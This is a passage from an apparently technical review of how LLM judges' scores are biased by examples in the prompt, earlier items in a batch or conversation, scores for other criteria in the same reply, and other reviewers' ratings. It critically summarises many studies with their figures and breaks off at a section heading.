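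For each query, Lail and Markham picked another query at random from the same category, such as mathematics or safety. GPT-5.4 scored a response to that second query once, and they added the query, response and score to the prompt as an example. The "high" version used a correct response, the "low" version used a rejected one, and "both" used one of each. The cross-category version took its example from a different category. The table shows the judge's accuracy with a single score per response and with the average of eight scores.

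| Example in the prompt | One score per response | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Low | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| High | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Cross-category | 72.4% | 81.7% |
| Both | 72.8% | 81.5% |

With a single score, every version of the example did slightly better than no example, by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval around the baseline is 2.1 points either way, so the smaller gains could easily be chance. With eight scores, the gains disappear. Lail and Markham write that every version then fell within 0.2 points of the result without an example, but in their table the high version is 0.5 points below it.

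Adding one sentence about what to look for in each category worked better than any example, raising accuracy to 74.7% with one score and 83.6% with eight. Lail and Markham think the example mainly stabilizes the scoring scale, since an example from another category helped as much as a high-scoring one from the same category. The two may also have performed alike because neither had much effect.

This benchmark detects anchoring poorly, because the same example was in the prompt for all four responses to a query. An example that lowered all four scores by a point would leave the winner unchanged. Lail and Markham report accuracy but not mean scores, so their results can't show whether such shifts occurred. A uniform shift matters if a team accepts every response with a score of at least 7, but not if it uses the judge to pick the best of four.

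### When one label outnumbers the others

Researchers knew that labelled examples in a prompt could bias a model's answers before AI judges became common. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 tasks such as deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, with a few labelled reviews in the prompt. The model favoured the label that appeared most often among the examples ("majority label bias") and the label that came last ("recency bias"). After three positive examples and then a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 called nearly 90% of the reviews negative, although half were positive. Changing only the order of four examples could raise its accuracy from 54% to 93%.

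Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by replacing the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give both labels the same probability, but after one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their correction divides each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". If a real review came out as 60% positive and 40% negative, the corrected values would be 0.60 / 0.618 ≈ 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 ≈ 1.05, and the verdict would change to negative. The correction, averaged over several such empty inputs, raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

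The method is harder to apply to grading. An empty essay deserves the lowest mark, so there is no obvious input for which every score should be equally likely.

Yoshida's main study tested for the same two biases in essay grading. Three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4 graded 72 essays by learners of English, using 118 prompts with up to three examples. The last example generally affected the scores more than the mix of examples did. For the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, the regression coefficients imply that changing the last example from low to high, with the mix held constant, raised a score by nearly 0.4 points on the five-point scale. The low and high examples were labeled 2 and 4, so the anchoring index is about 0.19. The same change shifted scores from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 by only about 0.06 points, and the two later versions showed no clear pull toward the last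 example's score.

In that version of GPT-3.5, scores were slightly higher when more of the examples had low scores. This is a contrast effect, the opposite of the last example's pull toward its own label. As in the experiment with reference answers, the example essays changed along with their labels.

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) found a much larger effect on accept-or-reject verdicts, but only in one direction. A small Llama model judged answers to questions about videos. The answers stayed the same, 200 from each of two datasets, while the four examples in the judge's prompt changed. One set of examples had three rejections and one acceptance, two sets were balanced, and one had three acceptances and one rejection.

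On the NExT-QA dataset, human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted between 55% and 58% when its examples were balanced or mostly rejections, but 86% when they were mostly acceptances. On MSVD-QA, human annotators accepted 63.5%, while the judge accepted between 61.5% and 66% with the balanced and mostly rejected examples and 83% with the mostly accepted ones. About half of the extra acceptances were wrong. With mostly accepted examples, the judge wrongly accepted 66 NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected only 7, while with the other sets it made the two kinds of error about equally often.

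Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward accepting, so examples of acceptance pushed it further while examples of rejection had to overcome that lean. They didn't record the probabilities that would test this. They also used only one set of examples in each direction, and the set of mostly acceptances had a different mix of question types. The jump is too large to ignore, but it would take several sets at each ratio of acceptances to rejections to show that rejections have no effect.

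The direction matters because designers often pick good answers as examples, so a typical prompt may unintentionally bias the judge toward acceptance. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the labels and averaging over several sets of examples. That should remove the inflation, but it wouldn't make this judge reliable, because even with balanced examples, its agreement with people on individual answers was only fair.

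### The choice of a fixed comparison answer

Pairwise judging puts no score in the prompt for the judge to copy, but in benchmarks with one fixed comparison model, the result still depends on which model the designer picks. To measure how much, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had five judges compare all pairs of their 22 models on 750 prompts, then checked how well the ranking from each comparison model matched the full ranking. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

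With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.957 when the comparison model was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest. The choice of comparison model mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst comparison model to the best improved agreement with a human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while the best and worst of the five judges differed by 0.18 when they compared all pairs.

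The cause here is lost information, not a pull toward a number. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts can't show which of the other models is better. An average pair of models got different verdicts on only 45% of prompts when o3 was the comparison model, against 61% for o3-mini. Showing that one model beats another 55% of the time takes about 617 prompts with different verdicts, or 1,372 prompts in total with o3 and 1,012 with o3-mini. The benchmark's 750 prompts are too few in either case.

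For three models or fewer, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing every pair, which takes no more comparisons than judging each model against an outside one. To rank more models, they suggest using a mid-ranked model as the comparison point and trying it on a small sample first. In their tests, ten prompts were enough to place the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative choices.

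## Items graded earlier in the same session

When a judge grades many items in one session, each finished item and its score stay in the judge's input while it grades the next. Unlike reference answers, these scored examples were not chosen to illustrate a standard, and their scores describe other work. They should not affect the next grade unless the task calls for grading on a curve.

### Why designers grade in batches

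Every grading prompt repeats the same instructions and rubric. Batch grading avoids most of the repetition by putting many items in one prompt and asking for all the scores in one reply. Some systems instead keep one conversation open and send the items one after another.

In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculate the number of input tokens used per item. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens and each item takes 200, grading each item in a fresh prompt uses 1,200 input tokens per item. In a batch of 25, the items share one copy of the instructions, so each uses 1,000/25 + 200 = 240 tokens, or 80% fewer.

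Much of that saving is possible without batches. Providers can store, or cache, the opening of a prompt and charge less when the next call begins with the same text. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, a separate prompt for each item costs the equivalent of 0.1 × 1,000 + 200 = 300 tokens, only 60 more than in the batch. However, the shared instructions have to come first and meet a minimum length of between 512 and 4,096 tokens, depending on the model.

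In a batch, the judge writes its scores one at a time. When it reaches the twelfth of 25 items, it has read all of them and written eleven scores. Each of those scores is a possible anchor, and the other items' texts may also affect the grade.

### Search results after good and bad openers

*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this on AI judges. The test used ten search queries, such as one about the life cycle of a flea, and passages that people had already rated for relevance from 0 to 3. Each batch opened with four or eight passages that people had rated all 0 or all 3. The next four or eight passages were rated 2 and were the same in both versions. Chen and colleagues repeated this with 20 random draws of passages per query, at temperature 0.

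The table gives the mean score of the later passages after good openers minus their mean score after bad ones, averaged over the ten queries. A negative figure means contrast.

| Judge | 4 openers, 4 later passages | 4 openers, 8 later passages | 8 openers, 8 later passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.49 | −0.38 | −0.56 |
| GPT-4 | −0.59 | −0.50 | −0.77 |
| Llama-2-13B | −0.39 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
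| Llama-2-70B | −0.39 | −0.02 | +0.05 |

Three of the four judges scored the later passages lower after good openers than after bad ones in every version of the test. GPT-4's scores moved the most. With eight openers, it gave the later passages an average of 1.29 after good openers and 2.06 after bad ones. The human ratings of the two sets of openers are 3 points apart, so using those ratings in place of GPT-4's own scores for the openers gives an anchoring index of −0.77/3 ≈ −0.26.

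Llama-2-70B showed the same contrast as the smaller Llama in the shortest batches but not in the longer ones. Chen and colleagues report a reversal for batches of eight and eight, but the evidence is weak. The p-value is 0.049, and the later passages scored significantly higher after good openers for five queries but significantly lower for two.

The experiment didn't have the judge grade the later passages alone, so it is unclear whether good openers lowered the scores, bad openers raised them, or both. The openers were also as extreme as the scale allows, while an ordinary batch mixes good and bad items, so typical shifts are probably smaller. The direction of the shift wasn't the same for every query. For one about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4 gave higher scores after good openers in two of the three versions.

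The design follows a 2013 study of human assessors by Scholer, Kelly and colleagues. According to Chen and colleagues, assessors in that study who started with irrelevant documents rated later ones higher than those who started with moderately or highly relevant ones. Researchers call this threshold priming, because the first documents seem to set the threshold for the rest. But a 2015 study by Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz found assimilation, meaning that people tended to rate the second document higher when the first was highly relevant. The human evidence alone was not enough to predict which effect AI judges would show.

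Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, using later passages rated 1 as well as 2. They tried to reduce the effect by telling the judge to imitate a personality, such as someone very open to experience. They report how often each personality gave a smaller difference than the default prompt, which assigned no personality, but not the size or direction of the default difference. Readers therefore can't tell whether the contrast also occurs in the newer Llama models. The paper gives the number of queries as 49 in most places and 39 in one.

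The personalities don't look like a dependable remedy. Across ten personalities, three models and eight versions of the test, the personality beat the default in 136 of 240 comparisons (57%), compared with about half if personalities made no difference. High openness beat the default in all eight comparisons for the larger Llama but in only two of eight for GPT-3.5. Chen, Fang and colleagues also didn't check whether the scores remained accurate, so a judge that gave every passage the same score would count as a success.

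### Screening papers in batches of 20

*Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) includes the missing baseline condition. Two models decided from titles and abstracts which papers belonged in five literature reviews, first one paper per prompt and then in random batches of 20. Batching changed between 1.3% and 26.7% of the decisions, depending on the model and the review. The table shows the net change, in percentage points, in the share of papers the model included.

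| Share of papers that belong in the review | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 |

The Llama results look like a contrast effect. Batching led the judge to include more papers where most were irrelevant, and far fewer where half were relevant. But contrast should raise inclusions most where relevant papers are rarest, and the largest rise came instead in the review where 17.4% were relevant. Only one review was balanced, which also limits the evidence. Hida and colleagues suggest that the judge may drift toward including a moderate share of each batch, as if filling a quota. This would be hard to distinguish from contrast here, since either could lead the judge to include the least irrelevant paper in a poor batch.

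Random noise probably doesn't explain the Llama results. When Hida and colleagues added a sentence to the batch prompts giving the true, low share of relevant papers, none of the model's 6,642 decisions changed. The added sentence therefore also failed to correct the model's tendency to judge too many papers relevant.

An item's position in a batch can also affect its score. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (Korikov, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared batch scores with scores given one passage at a time. GPT-4o's scores were close under both methods. Claude Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro typically gave passages much lower scores in a batch than individually, except at the very front. If the best passages came first, as they usually do in search results, the later ones could have scored lower by contrast. The models could equally have scored the first passages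 more generously because they came first, so a test of contrast needs to vary the first items while keeping the later ones in the same positions.

### Short answers graded with 24 others

Batches are an obvious way to grade a class's work, but there seem to be no tests of order effects in batches of full essays. Xie and Alanwar tested harmful comments, restaurant-style reviews and short answers to science questions. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded 2,000 items of each kind, both alone and in random batches of 25.

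A model can grade the same answer differently depending on the batch it appears in. One question asked how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance, and a student correctly wrote that the optimum lies within the range. Qwen3-4B marked this answer correct, with a probability of 0.97, when it graded it alone. It marked the same answer partially correct in two random batches and correct in a third.

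For the short answers and the harmful comments, moving an item to a new random batch changed 11% to 22% of pass-or-fail decisions. Trivial edits, such as renaming the item labels or rewording the instructions, changed 4% to 8%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, were more consistent but still changed 6% to 15% of their decisions from one batch to another.

An ordinary accuracy check could easily miss this effect. Xie and Alanwar used AUROC to measure how well the five smaller judges' scores separated items that people had put in different classes. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Batching changed it by between −0.033 and +0.010, because it removes some errors and introduces others, leaving the total about the same.

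Small changes in scores can also cause many changes in decisions. Xie and Alanwar model each decision as an underlying score that either exceeds a threshold or doesn't. If the threshold is at the median and the batch accounts for a share D of the variance in scores, the share of decisions that differ between two batches is

arccos(1 − D) / π

For D = 1% this gives 4.5%, and for D = 10% it gives 14.4%. When D is small, the result grows roughly with the square root of D, so cutting the batch's share of the variance to a quarter only halves the number of changed decisions.

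Xie and Alanwar tested which features of a batch affect an item's score by reordering its neighbours, moving the item or replacing the neighbours. The order of the neighbours explained 42% to 69% of the difference between batches in the underlying scores, and the item's own position explained 9% to 32%. Which neighbours it had explained 11% to 22% in the most precise test. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025) also found that order mattered more than which neighbours were present, for a model that picks out relevant documents in batches of ten. Reordering the batch accounted for 36% of the variance in the model's verdicts and changing the other documents for about 9%, while the remaining 55% occurred even when the batch stayed the same.

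The quality of earlier items may still matter despite these figures, because changing the order also changes which items come before a given one. If four excellent answers move from after a mediocre one to before it, any contrast effect on its score will count as an effect of order.

Taking a majority vote over several runs removes only part of the effect. After a majority vote over nine different orders of the same batch, 52% to 60% of the disagreements between batches remained. A majority vote over fifteen random batches still differed from the single-item verdict for 12.6% of items, compared with 16.0% for one batch. Part of the effect is therefore a systematic shift rather than noise. However, when the majority vote and the single-item verdict disagreed, the majority vote matched the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

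### Long runs of yes and no

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested models that grade items one at a time in a conversation. Each model judged whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy, either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with the answers already filled in. Those answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. They were correct, so mostly "no" answers meant mostly bad items. Twelve models judged 63 test items in 84,088 calls, with ten repeats per condition.

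The history changed the majority verdict in 15.3% of comparisons (29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals). Noise probably explains only a small part of this, because repeated verdicts in the baseline condition agreed 96.9% of the time on average. Another source of error is the 7% of replies, mostly from two of the models, that Temkit's program couldn't read as "yes" or "no".

The paper is inconsistent about which way the verdicts moved. Temkit defines a bias score as the target answer's share after the history minus its share in the baseline condition. The target is "no" after histories that are mostly "no" or evenly split, and "yes" after histories that are mostly "yes". The last column of the table uses this definition.

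| Earlier answers | Target answer | Average bias score | Change in "yes" answers, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Evenly split | "no" | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

Temkit's main text instead treats the two negative scores as shifts toward "no". On that reading, "yes" is 16.6 points more common after mostly "yes" histories than after mostly "no" ones, which would be assimilation. Under the formula, "yes" is 6 points less common after mostly "yes" histories, which would be contrast.

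Other results in the paper support the formula. In a fresh conversation, the average probability that the reply to a code question would begin with "Yes" was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.14 for Llama 3.2 3B. It rose after both kinds of one-sided history. An appendix lists five comments that GPT-4.1 Nano rejected all ten times in a fresh conversation and approved all ten times after a mostly "no" history. Each has a bias score of −1, and Temkit does describe the shift here as a move away from the history.

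The arithmetic supports the same conclusion. After 50 evenly split answers, Llama 3.2 3B's average bias score on the code questions was −0.45. If the model already answered "no" about 86% of the time, its "no" rate could not have risen by another 45 points. But these checks cover only small models and mostly one kind of question. Temkit has released the data, so a recount could resolve this, but for now the study is poor evidence for either contrast or assimilation.

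Its other findings depend less on the sign. Longer histories didn't clearly cause larger shifts. Within each kind of history, the correlation between length and bias score was between −0.06 and 0.03. In Llama 3.2 3B, however, the token probability of "Yes" rose by a further 0.04 between 5 and 50 turns when the history was mostly "no", and by 0.13 when it was mostly "yes". Temkit tested no history shorter than five turns, so the effect might already reach its full size after one turn.

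Shifts were larger on items where the judge's verdict was uncertain. The average bias score was −0.135 for the most uncertain items and −0.041 for those that got the same verdict every time in the baseline condition. The absolute size of the shift had a correlation of 0.47 with uncertainty, but noise inflates that figure, because two sets of ten answers from a judge equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" will differ by about 18 points on average even if the prompt stays the same. Xie and Alanwar found a similar pattern in batch grading, where 14% to 38% of decisions changed on items whose verdicts were uncertain when graded alone, compared with 6% to 21% on the others.

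Much of the shift may come from having judged earlier items at all, regardless of the verdicts. An evenly split history had nearly as large an effect as a mostly "no" one. When Temkit replaced 50 evenly split judgments with factual questions, such as the capital of France, the shift fell from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

This weakens one of Temkit's conclusions. He put five one-sided turns at the start, at the end or throughout a 50-turn conversation, found average bias scores of −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, and concluded that position doesn't matter. But the other 45 turns were evenly split, and 50 evenly split turns averaged about −0.38 for the same two models and questions, so the five one-sided turns may have had no effect wherever they were.

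In a smaller test, three models judged all 21 items of a domain in one conversation, so the history consisted of their own verdicts. "No" became steadily more common when the items ran from good to bad, but this would have happened even if the history had no influence, because the bad items came last. Temkit recommends mixing good and bad items if separate conversations are too expensive. In this test, however, the average bias score was −0.116 with mixed items and −0.015 with sorted ones, so mixing didn't bring the verdicts closer to those from fresh conversations.

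### What might decide between contrast and assimilation

The clearest evidence on direction comes from the search passages and shows contrast. However, an older GPT-3.5 model, described in the previous section, gave essay scores that moved toward the score of the last example. Nobody seems to have directly tested why one set-up produces contrast and another assimilation, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

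The texts and scores of earlier items may have opposite effects. The texts may cause contrast, while a run of high scores may make another high score more likely as the next token. A batch contains both, so the net shift would depend on which effect is stronger for a given model and batch length. That could explain why Llama-2-70B showed contrast in short batches and almost no effect in long ones.

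Xie and Alanwar came close to testing this. They stopped the judge just before it wrote the score for one item, then changed the context before that point. Replacing the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, replacing the neighbouring items' texts changed 9% to 26%, and replacing both changed 9% to 22%. Both texts and verdicts matter, at least in these small models. Their effects don't add up, perhaps because verdicts that don't fit the texts affect the judge in a different way.

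Xie and Alanwar also lowered all the earlier verdicts by one level, except those already at the bottom, which changed between 8% and 54% of decisions. Raising them changed between 5% and 33%. They report only how many decisions changed, not in which direction, so it is unknown whether these changes were assimilation or contrast.

Earlier verdicts might also cause a contrast effect even if the model doesn't compare the texts. Daniel Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, and found that they tend to avoid long streaks of the same decision. A language model trained on human writing might have picked up a similar habit. If so, it would be more likely to give a "no" verdict after many "yes" verdicts, whatever the items were like.

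The grading scale may also matter. Parducci (1965) found that people rate an item relative to the range of items they have seen. A judge with several scores to choose from could do the same by giving its top score to the best passage in a poor batch. This may be less likely with a yes-or-no question, although the screening results suggest that it can still happen. Grading the same batches once from 0 to 3 and once as relevant or irrelevant would be a simple check.

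Ambiguity affects the size of the shift. For the reviews, where the judges had to predict a star rating and nearly always got its general level right, a new batch changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions. Whether ambiguity also affects the direction is unknown. An unclear rubric might make a judge rely more on comparing items, which would favour contrast, or more on its earlier verdicts, which would favour assimilation.

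Two changes to the search-passage experiment could separate these explanations. One is to add a baseline condition in which the judge scores the later passages alone. The other is to have the judge read the openers but score a later passage before scoring any of them. If the contrast remains without earlier scores, the openers' texts are enough to cause it. If it disappears, the earlier scores are probably necessary, and the next step would be to keep the openers the same and change only their scores.

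## Scores given to other criteria in the same reply

Rubrics often require several scores for one piece of work, such as separate marks for an essay's grammar, structure and argument. If a judge gives them all in one reply, each score may anchor the ones that follow. Unlike scores for different items in a batch, these all apply to the same text, so they should be somewhat similar.

### How the first score reaches the second

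Suppose a prompt contains a summary of a news article and asks for a coherence score and then a consistency score, each from 1 to 10. The judge samples a coherence score, say 6, which becomes part of its input. It then samples the consistency score from a distribution that depends on both the prompt and the 6. A third score would also depend on the first two. If each score is requested in a separate call, the consistency score depends only on its own prompt.

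Random variation in the first score can affect the later ones. Suppose the judge scores this summary's coherence first, giving it 6 in half of all calls and 8 in the other half, and would give the summary 9 for consistency in a separate call. If the anchor's weight is 0.2, the weighted-average model predicts a mean consistency score of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4 after a coherence score of 6, and 8.8 after an 8, a difference of 0.4 points.

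Scores can also resemble each other without anchoring. A judge may give a fluent, confident text higher scores on every criterion, including factual accuracy, even if it scores each criterion in a separate call. Psychologists use the term "halo effect" when a rater's scores on separate criteria resemble each other more than the work justifies. Edward Thorndike described the effect in people in 1920. Both a general impression of the text and anchoring on scores already in the reply can cause it.

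### A correlation of 0.979

*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) is an early study of this effect in AI judges. It used SummEval, a dataset with expert ratings of 16 machine-written summaries for each of 100 news articles. GPT-4 scored coherence (how well the sentences work together), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency and relevance in one reply, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the experts' scores. Stureborg and colleagues call this an anchoring effect.

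The two correlations appear only in a figure caption, which doesn't give the number of summaries or specify whether the calculation used individual summaries or group averages, which would correlate more strongly. The comparison with experts also exaggerates the difference. The experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, while GPT-4 gave many more low scores for it. The small variation in the experts' consistency scores limits how strongly they can correlate with other scores.

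Another result in the paper makes anchoring more plausible. When GPT-4 scored the same criterion repeatedly, its scores had an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.587, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If the 0.979 correlation describes individual summaries scored with the same settings, GPT-4's coherence score matched the consistency score in the same reply better than a second consistency score would have. A general impression could hardly explain that alone, because independent noise in the two scores would keep their correlation well below 1. But alpha and correlation are different measures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

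### Moving a criterion down the list

Stureborg and colleagues also had GPT-3.5-Turbo score all four criteria in one reply and varied the position of coherence. Agreement between its coherence scores and the experts', measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth.

This result bears on anchoring more directly than the correlation does, because the judge, the summaries and the criterion stay the same and the main change is how many scores the judge has already written. A general impression of the summary should affect the coherence score equally in every position, so it can't easily explain the drop.

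Still, the drop is small, it doesn't continue from third place to fourth, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for it. Lower agreement with experts also doesn't show that the coherence scores moved toward the earlier ones, since the coherence scores may have become noisier further down the list.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, ran a larger version with six open-weight judges. The judges scored 96 stories on six criteria and 400 summaries on four, from 1 to 5 and without written feedback. The researchers rotated the list of criteria forwards and backwards so that each criterion appeared in each position equally often. Position affected the scores in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. The difference in score between a criterion's best and worst positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset,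 and the largest was 0.80.

The order of criteria affects scores, but this test varied position, not the value of the earlier scores. A judge that became stricter with each criterion would give similar results even if it ignored those scores. Padolsey's blog post *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports a similar pattern in tests at the Collective Intelligence Project, where he works. Clarity scores were about 3.5% lower when clarity came last than when it came earlier.

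### Halo in the essay audit

*LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay-scoring audit from August 2026, measured the halo effect in newer judges. Its author registered the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, 110,571 calls in Portuguese and English. The main halo figures come from 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Twelve judges each scored every essay on five competencies in a single call, giving each competency a score from 0 to 200 in steps of 40.

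Good essays tend to do well on every competency, so a correlation between the raw scores would not be evidence of halo. The audit therefore fits a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. It then correlates the residuals, which are the actual scores minus the predicted ones. For example, if the model predicts 120 for both grammar and argument and the judge gives 160 for both, each residual is +40. The halo figure is high if a judge's residuals usually rise and fall together, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

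The average across the twelve judges was 0.264, and individual figures ranged from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. All six Claude models were between 0.15 and 0.22.

Whether this is worse than human halo is unclear. In the registered comparison, trained human raters of English essays averaged only 0.148. But those were different essays with different criteria, so the audit later had eleven judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters. The result reversed:

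| English essay set | Median judge | First human rater | Second human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The human figures had been between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model was fitted to the human scores alone. They probably rose because, with eleven AI judges in the model, "overall quality" mostly reflects the AI judges' opinion. If a human rater likes an essay more than the AI judges do, that preference stays in all of the rater's residuals and looks like halo. The audit treats the human comparison as unresolved.

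The halo measure removes the quality that the raters broadly agree on, but not one judge's own overall impression of an essay. A halo figure of 0.264 could therefore come from that impression, from anchoring on the scores already in the reply, or from both.

### The same criteria, together and apart

To isolate anchoring, the same judge has to score the same text on the same criteria twice, once in a single reply and once with a separate call for each criterion. A general impression of the text can affect the scores in both conditions, but the judge's context contains its earlier scores only in the single reply.

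Padolsey compared scoring criteria separately with scoring them together. In one example he describes, a model gave an argument 5.0 out of 5 for clarity when it scored only clarity, but 4.0 when it scored other criteria too. Scores for negative traits such as sexism were generally milder when the model scored criteria together. He gives no sample sizes or uncertainty intervals for these results, and a one-point drop on one argument could be noise.

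The essay audit provides better evidence. Six of its cheaper judges rescored 125 of the Portuguese essays, with a separate call for each competency. The halo figure fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16, so about half of the halo seems to come from scoring the criteria together. This test was not part of the registered plan. Each separate score came from a single call, so if the joint figure used averages of repeated calls, extra noise in the separate scores would explain some of the fall.

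The halo effect persists when a judge is given one criterion at a time. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, had GPT-3.5 score texts before and after edits designed to damage one quality. Changing a fact so that it contradicted the source lowered the score for non-contradiction by 3.68 points, as expected, but also lowered the score for grammar by 2.78 points, although the grammar was no worse. No other criterion's score was in view, so anchoring on such a score can't explain this part of the halo effect. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion brought slight and unstable improvements.

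*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is the largest comparison of joint and separate scoring. Three recent judges each gave 5,003 verdicts on texts including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric in one call. The criteria were worded identically in both. For about a tenth of the texts, the judges also repeated the whole-rubric call, which shows how many verdicts change by chance. The table covers those texts.

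| Judge | Verdicts that differ between joint and separate scoring | Verdicts that differ between two joint runs | Excess, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23% | 14% | 9.5 (6.1 to 12.7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 7% | 3.5 (0.7 to 6.4) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22% | 12% | 10.3 (6.5 to 14.1) |

Joint scoring changed more verdicts than chance would, though only slightly more for Gemini. The joint and separate runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could have contributed to the changes.

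Even this comparison changes more than the visibility of earlier scores, because the joint prompt also contains the descriptions of the other criteria, which might affect a score by themselves. A stricter baseline would keep the whole rubric in the prompt but request only one score. These judges also generate reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may determine several scores before the judge writes the first.

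### Measuring the pull from repeated calls

Repeating the same joint call can also separate anchoring from a general impression, as long as the reply starts with the scores. The text and prompt stay the same, so any impression that comes from them does too, but the first score still varies from call to call. If the second score tends to be higher when the first is higher, the first must have influenced it. In the invented example at the start of this section, consistency rose by 0.4 points when coherence rose by 2, so the estimated weight is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2.

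The essay audit's released data are already suitable for this analysis. The judges scored each Portuguese essay at least three times at temperature 0.7, in a compact format that left no room for written reasoning before the scores. This produced about 35,000 replies with five scores each. Reanalysing them would show how strongly each judge's later scores follow its earlier ones for the same essay. Any variation that remains at temperature 0 might affect several scores at once, so the judges that vary least at that setting would give the most reliable estimates.

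Experimenters can also test anchoring directly with models that let the user write the beginning of the reply. They could fill in a coherence score of 3 or 8, let the judge score consistency, and calculate the anchoring index from the mean consistency score for each filled-in value.

### Accuracy and cost

Stureborg and colleagues recommend asking for a score on only one criterion per reply. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), which covers second-language writing by graduate students, the models also tended to agree more with human assessors when scoring each criterion separately.

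The newer results are more mixed. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the accuracy of joint and separate scoring in 27 combinations of judge and dataset and found a clear difference in four. Joint scoring was less accurate in two of these, by 4.5 and 5.3 percentage points, and more accurate in the other two, by 5.9 and 6.1 points, both on essays by English learners.

Luna's results on those essays are consistent with a pull between the scores. Joint scoring lowered its accuracy on cohesion from 44.6% to 32.6%, but raised it on phraseology from 7.8% to 19.4% and on syntax from 13.2% to 30.6%. Luna's separate scores averaged well below the human ones. If they were furthest below on phraseology and syntax, moving all the scores closer together would improve accuracy on those two and could reduce it on cohesion. Accuracy figures alone can't confirm this, and a shared impression could have the same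 effect. But the example shows that a pull between criteria can raise accuracy when some of the separate scores are badly off.

In the same study, separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the money went on the judges' output, and a judge has to reason about and explain each verdict either way. A team that can't afford separate calls for everything could run them on a sample, as Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, along with a test that changes the order of the criteria.

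## Ratings from other reviewers

Several reviewers usually rate a scientific paper, and whoever makes the final decision can often see their ratings. At machine-learning conferences, an area chair reads the reviews and writes a meta-review, which sums them up and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. Language models can now draft meta-reviews. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), the models are better at combining opinions than at settling technical disputes, and they often produce a diluted compromise when reviewers fundamentally disagree.

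A reviewer's rating is usually an informative anchor, unlike the random earlier scores that Kapetanovic and colleagues used. How far a judge should move toward it depends on its source. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) analysed conference data and found that reviews written entirely by a model had higher scores than human reviews at every level of paper quality, and that their scores were barely higher for good papers than for weak ones. A judge may have no way of knowing that such a rating is nearly uninformative.

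### Guide scores for 98 papers

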